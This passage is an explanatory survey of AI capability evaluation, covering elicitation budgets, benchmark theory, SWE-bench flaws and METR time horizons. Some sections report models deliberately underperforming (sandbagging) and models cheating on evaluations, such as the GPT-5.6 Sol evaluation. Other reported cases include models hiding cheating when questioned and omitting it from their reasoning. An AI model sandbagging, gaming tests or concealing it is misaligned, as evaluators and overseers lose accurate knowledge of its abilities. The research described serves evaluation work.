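The two kinds of gain overlap, so they can't be added together. For HealthBench, which gives partial credit, the last column is the rise in the share of runs that reached the median score. The figures are averages, and models differed widely. On FrontierMath, the spread across models was nearly as large as the average gain.

More computing doesn't always help much. The software benchmarks gained little partly because their usual caps were already high, at least at the top of the published range. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarises this research, reports a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks when the cap rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. A reader who sees only the 1% gain could draw the opposite conclusion from one who sees only the 25% gain, though both figures come from the same experiments.

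A low token cap reduces performance most on long tasks, because they need the most tokens. One of AISI's simulated cyberattacks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. On AISI's narrower hacking tasks, raising the cap twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per attempt, increased the best models' estimated time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14, using a stricter success rate of 80%.

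Extra attempts help more when the agent gets feedback on whether each one succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with this feedback but only 9.3 without it. An attacker often gets such feedback, because a break-in either works or fails, but someone asking for medical advice doesn't. McFadyen and colleagues also gave credit if any submission was correct, even when the model later replaced it with a wrong one. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, but made no difference on SWE-Bench Pro.

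Fine-tuning usually demands the most from a tester, who needs some correct demonstrations and permission to train the model. It can recover skills that prompts miss. But *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) points out that fine-tuning doesn't help estimate what a model would gain from tools or a harness, so it can't replace the other methods. A long training run may also teach the model something new.

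### When to stop looking

A tester can always try something else to improve a system's performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, acknowledges that this leaves no clear boundary for how much elicitation to do. A score on its own is therefore a lower bound on what the system can do. A tester who claims that the system can't do better needs a rule for when to stop and a reason to think further effort wouldn't change much.

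One possible rule is to stop raising the token budget when extra computing no longer helps. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the full budget with the score at half of it, then convert the difference into points gained per tenfold increase in tokens. They call growth below one point weak. If an agent scores 59.5% with 5 million tokens and 60% with 10 million, the rate is 0.5 ÷ 0.30, or about 1.7 points, so the tester should keep raising the budget. (The 0.30 is the base-10 logarithm of 2, since the budget doubled.) On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving by this standard at the highest cap.

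The rule needs more data than it may seem to. McFadyen and colleagues ran each model 60 times under each type of feedback, five times on each of 12 FrontierMath problems. A single late success adds 1.7 points, which works out to 5.5 points per tenfold increase. Chance in one run can therefore make a flat curve look steep or hide real growth. A flat curve also applies only to the harness that produced it, because the agent may be stuck for lack of a tool that more tokens won't supply.

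For tests of dangerous abilities, Google DeepMind proposes matching the effort a motivated bad actor would put in. A tester could decide in advance, for example, to model a criminal group with two good programmers, three months and $50,000. This gives a negative result a definite meaning, though it depends on guessing correctly who might attack. Google DeepMind considers it too conservative to put in more effort than every likely attacker would, and says the right amount is an open question.

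Companies don't always explain their choice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company half marks on this point because it had listed prompting, fine-tuning and tools as elicitation methods but hadn't shown that its efforts would match an attacker's. Even a well-justified bound should have an expiry date, because $50,000 buys more computing each year and attackers learn new techniques from one another.

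### Models that underperform deliberately

Elicitation is harder if a model hides what it can do, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Taylor and colleagues describe several ways it could arise. A malicious developer could train a model to fail safety tests. A well-meaning developer could cause it by accident, through training that removes a dangerous skill only superficially. A sufficiently capable model might also underperform strategically.

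Natural cases of underperformance are difficult to study because nobody knows the model's true ability. Researchers therefore create artificial ones, often by training a model to do badly unless its prompt contains a password. They can use the password to measure the hidden ability, then test how much of it they can recover without the password. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes another established approach, instructing a model to underperform.

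Taylor and colleagues tested this in a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities, and a second team of three or four people had to identify which ones did. The second team worked for 160 person-hours without being allowed to train the models, and classified only one of the five correctly. They were confident that only one model was fit for release, and it was one of the two that hid abilities.

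Fine-tuning worked much better at recovering the hidden abilities. Training on a single correct demonstration of a task brought both sandbaggers up to at least the performance their passwords unlocked. For one of them, this success came only in a later analysis, because the investigators' second round, which lasted 80 person-hours, ended before they could try fine-tuning on the hacking tasks where it was underperforming. Testers who stop because they run out of time should say so, since that is a much weaker reason to stop than having tried everything promising.

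The same training was less reliable for identifying which models had been sandbagging. Even an honest model gained 10 points on science questions. On the hacking tasks, the sandbagger gained about 35 points, but entering its password raised its score by only 13, so most of the gain wasn't ability hidden behind the password. Training also produced near-perfect scores at tic-tac-toe, but the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the demonstration.

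Newer methods also work well on planted cases. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) adjusted a signal inside each model to match an honest reference. In eleven password-locked models, this recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between sandbagged and honest performance. But the relevant signal differed depending on whether prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had caused the underperformance, so a method calibrated on one cause may miss another.

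These results are encouraging about shallow, trained-in underperformance, but they are much weaker evidence about a model that sandbags for reasons of its own. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a natural sandbagger, which might adapt to resist elicitation. A natural sandbagger might also be easier to catch if it wrote out its plan while reasoning. Both of their sandbaggers came from the same original model, and their tests had clear correct answers. Testers may have no correct demonstration to give a model for a task that people can't yet do.

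*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) refers to earlier experiments in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1 underperformed even though researchers hadn't trained them to. Those experiments used situations designed to provoke the behaviour, so they don't show how often it happens in ordinary tests.

### The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation

Cheating can make a test overstate what a system can do. According to *AI models can cheat on evaluations*, by the US government's standards institute NIST, the testing company Scale AI found that models' performance fell by about 15% when it blocked a website that hosted many benchmarks. Some of the earlier successes had come from looking up answers.

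In June 2026, cheating made METR's entire evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, unreliable. METR detected a higher rate of cheating on its suite of software tasks than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. It defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows.

METR normally counts such runs as failures. It also calculated what would happen if it discarded them or counted them as successes.

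| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours. It amounts to nearly seven working weeks, far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work, so that interval rules out very little. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, a news report on the evaluation, notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR concluded that none of the figures was a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

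How a tester counts cheating can greatly change an agent's measured success rate. Suppose an agent tries 20 long repairs, completes six properly, fails four and cheats on ten. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the tester discards those runs, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The agent could have been capable of repairing anywhere from none to all of those ten honestly, so its success rate without cheating could be anywhere from 30% to 80%.

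Discarding cheating runs is risky for the same reason as discarding faults an agent never attempted. If the agent cheats mostly when it is stuck, the remaining runs make it look too capable. Testers also lose the data they need most. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding these runs left no results for several informative long tasks.

METR still judged that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. It relied on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI progress. This was reasonable, but a trend is poor evidence against a sudden departure from it. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. It said the review had not changed its conclusions, but that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

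Even METR's lowest estimate, 11.3 hours, is too high if METR missed any successful cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. AISI therefore uses an automated monitor and also reviews transcripts by hand.

### Is exploiting a test a capability?

Exploiting a test can be a capability, but it may not be the one the test was meant to measure. An agent that passes a software repair test through a bug in the test has shown that it can find and use the bug, but not that it can repair the software. A tester can often find out whether it can do the repair by closing the loophole and running the task again, since a proper repair would show that the agent had the ability all along.

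How much an exploit reveals about an agent's ability depends on how hard it was. Finding a published answer requires little more than a search, while getting past a well-built security barrier may require more skill than the original task. An exploit may also work only because the test's designers made one careless mistake, in which case it is a poor guide to what the agent could do elsewhere.

NIST argues that, for measurement, it matters whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, not whether the model meant to cheat. An honest misunderstanding can spoil a result as badly as a deliberate trick. But the evaluator's intent may differ from what users want, as with the airline loophole that Claude Opus 4.5 found.

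The distinction is especially awkward in tests of hacking. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, from CAISI, the NIST centre that evaluates AI models, describes a rule that an agent must exploit a particular security weakness, so causing the same damage another way counts as a failure. This is sensible if the aim is to measure skill at exploiting that weakness. But a website's owner would still want to know that the agent could take the site down, so the tester should report that separately.

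Rules can also be too strict. CAISI used to tell agents not to look up additional information about a weakness, even though human researchers would normally download and inspect the affected software. It changed the rule to allow this. Cutting off the internet prevents agents from looking up answers, but it can also deprive them of documentation and software they would have in real life. CAISI now runs its programming tests fully offline and allows limited internet access in its cybersecurity tests.

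### Checking a published result

Suppose a company reports that its agent repaired 60% of a set of faults, or that its model failed to break into any of 50 test websites. Readers can check several things:

- Was the score still rising when the budget ran out? A single score at a single budget doesn't answer this. When comparing two models, look for results across the same range of budgets.
- How many attempts did the system get, and how did it or anyone else know which one had worked?
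- Did the testers adjust their prompts and harness on separate tasks? They should also say which settings they tried and abandoned, since a long unreported search can produce a lucky winner.
- Did anyone read the transcripts? Failed runs may reveal a broken tool or a scoring error, and successful ones may reveal cheating. If the testers used an automated monitor, they should have checked it against human judgements.
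- What happened to the runs with cheating? The report should say how many there were and give the result with them counted as failures. If other reasonable treatments change the answer a lot, it should give those too.
- Was the model running properly? The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that the company hosting a model may run a degraded version. A large unexplained gap from the developer's own scores is a reason to investigate.
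- If the claim is that a model *can't* do something dangerous, whose efforts did the testers try to match? Fifty failures with a standard prompt say little about an attacker who can fine-tune the model and spend three months trying.

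## Inferring capability from benchmark scores

Suppose a company's result passes all these checks, and its agent did repair 60% of the faults in the test. A buyer with different faults to repair still has to work out what to expect from the agent. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that we always infer a capability from a score, and that the inference depends on a theory of what capability is.

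If one patient in a hundred has a disease, a program that declares everybody healthy is right 99% of the time, but it is useless because its job is to find the sick patients. Doctors can see why the 99% is misleading because they agree on what the program is for. People usually have no such agreement about a general-purpose AI model, so they take a higher benchmark score to mean "more capable" without saying at what.

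### Three theories of capability

*Classical test theory*, the simplest and most common theory, treats a score as a true score plus random error. An agent whose true success rate is 60% might repair 57% of the faults in one test and 62% in another, but the errors cancel out over many tests. The theory gives every fault equal weight. According to Jo and Wilson, almost everyone who reports an average score relies on this theory, usually without saying so.

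*Item response theory* assumes that a system has a latent ability, or unobserved level of skill, and that its chance of success on a task depends on both that ability and the task. The theory comes from testing people, and it underlies adaptive exams, which choose each question based on the previous answers.

*Cognitive diagnostic models* replace the single ability with a list of separate skills, and the tester decides in advance which skills each task requires. Suppose an agent writes excellent Python but can't read server logs. It repairs 90% of the faults that need only Python, because it occasionally slips, and 5% of the faults that also need the logs, because it occasionally guesses right. If 65% of the faults in a test need only Python, the agent will repair about 60% overall. A buyer whose faults all involve logs should expect it to repair only about 5%, which can't be inferred from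 the overall average.

A list of skills is more informative than an average, but only if the tester has chosen the right skills. The models that Jo and Wilson tested did badly at recommending films. When film recommendation counted as a test of social reasoning, these failures lowered the models' scores for that skill. Jo and Wilson then added world knowledge to the list and allowed the skills to depend on one another. Many of the failures now counted against world knowledge, and the scores for social reasoning were much higher, even though the models' answers had not changed.

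### How one ability produces different scores

The two-parameter version of item response theory uses this formula:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

- P(success) is the probability that the system succeeds on one item, such as a question or a fault.
- θ (theta) is the system's ability.
- b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale as ability. When θ equals b, the chance of success is 50%.
- a is the item's discrimination, which determines how sharply the chance of success rises with ability.
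- σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

If a repair agent has an ability of 1 and the faults have a discrimination of 1, its chance of success is σ(1), or 73%, on an easy fault with a difficulty of 0, and σ(−2), or 12%, on a hard fault with a difficulty of 3. The agent's score therefore depends heavily on the mix of faults.

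| Faults in the test | Calculation | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% easy, 20% hard | 0.8 × 73% + 0.2 × 12% | 61% |
| 20% easy, 80% hard | 0.2 × 73% + 0.8 × 12% | 24% |

Anybody who saw only the two scores would think they came from very different agents.

When Cognition replaced FrontierCode 1.1 with the stricter version 2.0, Claude Opus 5.5's score fell by 9 percentage points and Gemini 4 Argon's fell by 21, although neither model had become worse at programming.

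However, a single ability can't easily explain all of these results. In the formula, more ability makes success more likely on every item, so a model that is ahead on one set of tasks should be ahead on any other, apart from luck. But the model SWE-2 was ahead of Grok 4.7, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder 1.0 on the old version and behind all three on the new one. Unless this was luck, the new version requires something that SWE-2 is relatively bad at.

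If the discrimination a were 2 instead of 1, the same agent would repair 88% of the easy faults and 2% of the hard ones. Items with high discrimination separate strong systems from weak ones, so they count for more when a tester estimates ability. Two agents can each repair 60 of the same 100 faults and still get different ability estimates, because one repaired more of the faults that discriminate most.

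To fit the formula, a tester gives the same items to several systems. A computer then searches for the values of θ, a and b that make the observed successes and failures most likely. Only the difference between θ and b matters, so adding ten to every ability and difficulty would change nothing, and the tester has to fix the scale by convention. Jo and Wilson set it so that abilities average about 0 and have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 1. An ability of 1 is therefore about one standard deviation above the average of the models they tested, and an item counts as difficult if those models tended to fail on it.

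### What rewording does to a score

These theories usually assume that errors are random. This is a fairly good assumption about people, but language models can do systematically better or worse depending on a question's wording.

Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models on eight simple tasks, such as finding a word that rhymes with "declare" or picking out the sarcastic sentence. They reworded each question 20 ways, then compared each model's accuracy on the original wording with its average over the new ones. The two figures differed by up to 15 percentage points, and not always in the same direction. On the rhyming task, one Llama model scored below its average on the original wording, while one Qwen model scored above its average. For individual questions, a model's accuracy on a given wording typically differed from its average for that question by 10 to 50 points.

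Some rankings also changed. On questions about cause and effect, a Qwen model and a Gemma model each beat a larger model from the same family on the original wording. When Jo and Wilson averaged the scores over the new wordings, the larger model was ahead in both cases.

Adding more questions won't remove this kind of error if the same people write them all in the same style, so the tester has to vary the wording. GPT-4.1 and its smaller version were steadier. Their scores differed by up to about 8 points on film recommendation and somewhat more on graduate-level science questions. Jo and Wilson call that part of the work an initial probe, and those models are now old, so current systems may be even steadier. Even so, a lead of two or three points on a single wording is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

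Averaging over wordings is a choice about what capability means. It suits a company whose customers will describe faults in their own words, whereas Harding and Sharadin's approach of testing each model under its best conditions suits a tester worried about misuse.

Developers need a theory of capability if they use a benchmark score to tell customers what an agent can do. Some developers treat benchmarks as quick engineering aids and see no need for such a theory, which is reasonable when they run the same test every night to check whether a change has broken anything.

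### Demand-level profiles

In item response theory, an item's difficulty depends on which systems took the test. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) avoid this by rating what each task demands. They wrote 18 rubrics, including ones for logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and understanding other people's minds. Each has levels from 0, for a task that doesn't need the skill, to 5 or more. One well-known puzzle asks where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away. It might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

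The language model GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of the questions, its ratings agreed closely with those of five people.

Zhou and colleagues then measured 15 models on each scale. To measure knowledge of the natural sciences, for example, they used only questions on which no other demand was rated higher. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each model's success rates across the levels and defined the model's ability as the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3, so it should get about half of the questions at level 4.3 right, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5.

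Llama's average accuracy on those questions was 62%. If a tester repeated every level 5 question 500 times, the average would drop below 40%. But the success rate at level 5 would not change, so the ability would still be 4.3.

The units of this scale come from the rubrics, so a model's ability score doesn't change when somebody tests a new model. That is an advantage over ordinary item response theory. The scale still depends on human choices, because the wording of the rubric determines the distance between levels 3 and 4.

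Some tasks are hard for reasons that have little to do with skill. A question with ten additions is harder to get entirely right than a question with one, but it doesn't require more mathematical ability. Zhou and colleagues therefore also rate how long a task would take a competent person and how unusual the task is. A nineteenth rating covers how hard the answer is to guess.

A profile can help predict and explain failures. Suppose a repair agent has an ability of 4 for logical reasoning but only 2 for identifying relevant information. Even if its average score is excellent, it will probably fail on a fault that demands a 4 for identifying relevant information, such as one whose cause is somewhere in thousands of lines of logs.

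To test such predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program for each model to estimate the model's chance of getting a question right from the question's 19 ratings. They scored each program by its AUROC, the chance that the program gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one the model got wrong. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and so does relying on the model's average score, because every question then gets the same estimate.

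The program's AUROC was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of its training, and 0.75 on entire benchmarks left out. A language model fine-tuned to make the same predictions from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but scored 0.79 on new ones. Its estimates on new tasks were off by 7.5 percentage points on average, compared with about 2 for the program that used the ratings.

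These are good results for predicting individual answers. For the buyer of a repair agent, 0.75 is the most relevant figure, because the faults the agent has to repair may not resemble any benchmark. Even that figure may be too optimistic, since Zhou and colleagues tested models on written questions rather than agents on long tasks. They also included too few very hard questions to challenge the best models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, let alone current ones.

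### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, compresses a model's results into one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They use nearly the same formula as item response theory, but apply it to whole benchmarks instead of individual questions:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. The slope α_b is low for a benchmark whose questions vary a lot in difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

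Nobody has run every model on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Their method relies on overlaps between the sets of benchmarks that different models have taken. Suppose that all slopes are 1, and that an old model scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a medium one. The medium benchmark is then 2 units harder. If a new model scores 73% on the medium benchmark and 27% on a hard one, it must be 2 units more capable than the old model. The old model should score about 5% on the hard benchmark, although nobody has tested it there.

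A computer does this for all the scores at once to find the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. The zero point and the size of a unit are again arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. Only differences between values are meaningful, so a model at 150 is not "15% more capable" than one at 130. A gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

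The index now combines 41 benchmarks, and a model needs results on at least four to get a value. Its main advantage is that it can compare models from different years that have no useful benchmark in common. Researchers also use it to look for changes in the pace of progress.

With this method, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the questions and answers would be the same. Adding new results can change the values of old models. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because few models had done well on them yet. If every model scores close to zero, it is hard to tell a difficult benchmark from an extremely difficult one.

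### Is there one general ability?

A single number is a sensible summary only if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, and on the whole they do. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models in exactly the same order and 0 means no relationship. The figure was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

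Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of benchmark scores, which looks for weighted sums of the scores that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. One sum, which gave similar positive weights to many different benchmarks, captured about half of the variation. The sum that captured the next most was of borderline statistical significance. Models that ranked high on it were good at acting as agents but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all Claude models, hence the name "Claudiness".

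Some of this agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which pushes up the correlations. Similarly, shoe size predicts vocabulary well among children aged six to sixteen, because both increase with age, but hardly at all among ten-year-olds. A general factor is therefore more useful for explaining why this year's models beat those of three years ago than for helping a buyer choose among this month's best three.

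Researchers also disagree about how many factors there are. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, which discusses Zhou and colleagues' approach, one 2023 study of language models found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while another found only one. The number depends on which models and tests the researchers include.

A strong general factor has two possible explanations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In a deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. In a contingent world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

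In a deep world, a higher ECI is good evidence that a model will also do better at tasks nobody has tested. In a contingent world, it is much weaker evidence, because the developer may never have worked on those tasks. Epoch AI sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The models in that analysis are now old, though, and the truth could easily lie between the two views.

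The profiles Zhou and colleagues measured are another reason not to rely on a single number. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models that reasoned step by step were clearly better at quantitative and logical reasoning and at understanding other minds, though only about 300 questions tested that last ability. A developer can therefore raise a model's average score by making it larger or by training it to reason, and the two methods produce quite different models.

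Ho and colleagues also found exceptions to the general ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity, and the software index would be a better starting point for someone buying a software-repair agent. Epoch AI also notes that specialised models may get a low general ECI despite being very capable in their own field, so a low ECI would not show that a model built for hacking is safe.

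### What went wrong with SWE-bench Verified

An index or profile is only as good as the scores that go into it, and several problems can distort a score at once, as they did with SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an earlier one. Three software engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

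One problem was faulty tests, which serve as the benchmark's answer key. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests rejected correct repairs for not matching details that the description never mentioned. For example, one repair had to include a function called "get_annotation", a name the description didn't give. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description didn't mention. In one case, the tests covered three bugs when the description covered only one.

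About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. If no system could solve them legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier.

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best systems score so close to its maximum that it hardly distinguishes between them. Epoch AI says this tends to happen within one to three years. Under item response theory with a discrimination of 1, agents with abilities of 5 and 6 would score 99.3% and 99.8% on faults of difficulty 0, but 50% and 73% on faults of difficulty 5. Faulty tests can make a benchmark saturate well below 100%, so a reader may think there is room for improvement when there is hardly any.

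OpenAI also found *contamination*, the presence of test material in a model's training data. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the setting and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, 31 successes are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had improved over the previous six months. That doesn't prove that memory caused the improvement, since earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks.

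To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task. All three models reproduced the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash did so when the prompt identified the task only by its ID.

Contamination and faulty tests make each other worse. If a test requires a function name that the task description doesn't give, a model that has memorized the original fix can pass, while a model that works out a different correct fix will probably fail. As the sound tasks become easy for every leading model, differences between the models' scores depend increasingly on the faulty tasks.

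The Decoder points out that OpenAI may have had a strategic interest in its verdict, because a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better. But OpenAI also published evidence against its own model, and outsiders can easily check the flaws in the tests. OpenAI says the benchmark did give a strong signal of progress after its release, when the best models still failed many of the valid tasks.

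OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but a new audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If that is right, the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, because passing every sound task would give it only 70%. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete repair can pass, which raises scores. Overly strict tests lower them, so readers can't correct for broken tasks just by adding a few points.

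Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. This would include the results of audits, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. The second score could distinguish agents that tie on the full benchmark. Suppose two agents each pass 405 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 81%. One passes 405 of the 418 tasks without known flaws and none of the 82 flawed ones. The other passes 374 of the tasks without known flaws and 31 of the flawed ones. On the cleaner subset, their scores are 97% and 89%.

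Even a benchmark with sound, secret and difficult tasks may lack *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Zhou and colleagues checked this with their demand ratings. One benchmark, based on civil service exams, was meant to test logical reasoning but also made considerable demands on most of the other scales, so a model could fail for reasons unrelated to logic. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time covered too narrow a range of difficulty to show reliably whether a model had improved.

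*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* warns that evaluators may confuse the quality they care about with the metric they use as a proxy for it, for instance by treating every repair that passes the tests as good. The problems in SWE-bench Verified also all come from 12 projects, so even if its tests were perfect, the benchmark would be a poor guide to how well a model would repair a bank's payment software.

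## Measuring how fast capability grows

SWE-bench Verified stopped showing how fast models were improving once the best models scored close to its practical maximum. Any fixed test eventually runs out of hard problems, so scores can level off while models keep improving.

A harder test has the opposite problem, because older models fail nearly everything on it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) argues that this prevents meaningful comparison between models as far apart as GPT-2 (2019) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025). The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by linking many benchmarks, but a point on the index has no meaning outside it. Hours of skilled human work are easier to interpret, since most people can picture a job that takes an engineer a day. A scale of working time also has no maximum, because there is always a longer job.

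Kwa and colleagues at METR therefore measure an AI system by its *time horizon*, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

### How METR measures a horizon

METR starts with tasks that a computer can score. The 2025 suite had 170 of them. In one of the shortest, the agent had to pick out the shell script from four file names, which took people three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation took people nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster took them eight hours.

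METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks and times them. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, by professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which limits the influence of one very slow person. If one engineer takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Failed attempts don't count, although nearly half of the attempts on the longer tasks failed.

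Next, each agent tries each task several times, and METR records every run as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance. A computer then fits this curve to the agent's results:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is how long the task takes people, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the formula from item response theory, except that a task's difficulty is based on how long it takes people instead of how many AI systems fail it.

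The logarithms make every doubling of human time count the same, whether from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. The values of h and β are the ones that best fit the agent's successes and failures. The fit gives less weight to tasks that resemble one another, so a family of nine similar tasks counts as much as three unrelated ones.

Finally, METR plots the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates. If the points lie along a straight line, the horizon is growing exponentially, and the slope gives the doubling time.

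### A worked example

Suppose a repair agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. An 80% success rate means four successes for every failure, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Dividing by the slope gives 1.386 ÷ 0.6 = 2.31, so the 80% horizon is 16 hours halved 2.31 times. That is 16 ÷ 2^2.31, or about 3.2 hours.

| Human time for the repair | Chance that the agent succeeds |
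|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% |
| 3.2 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 65% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 35% |
| 64 hours | 23% |

The fivefold gap between the two horizons is typical of the models Kwa and colleagues studied, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. But the gap depends on the slope. An agent with the same 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 1.2 would have an 80% horizon of about 7.2 hours, which would make it much more useful for day-long repairs. A buyer who sees only the 50% horizon would miss this difference.

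### What a horizon does not mean

A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 16 hours, not to how long the agent runs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent that ran all week without fixing anything would not have a longer horizon as a result.

The agent also can't necessarily do everything an experienced employee does in two working days, because METR times people who are new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues tested some of METR's own software issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. At that ratio, an issue that takes a contractor 16 hours would take a maintainer between 53 minutes and just over three hours.

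The 50% is an average across tasks, so a system's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across METR's data. When a system tried a task repeatedly, all its attempts had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Retrying a failed task therefore helps less than it would if attempts were independent.

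Horizons also don't measure the total amount of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them at once. The long tasks METR has in mind are more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

Converting a horizon into a share of jobs is even less reasonable, because most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that AI can do every job with an eight-hour day.

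### Estimates and doubling times

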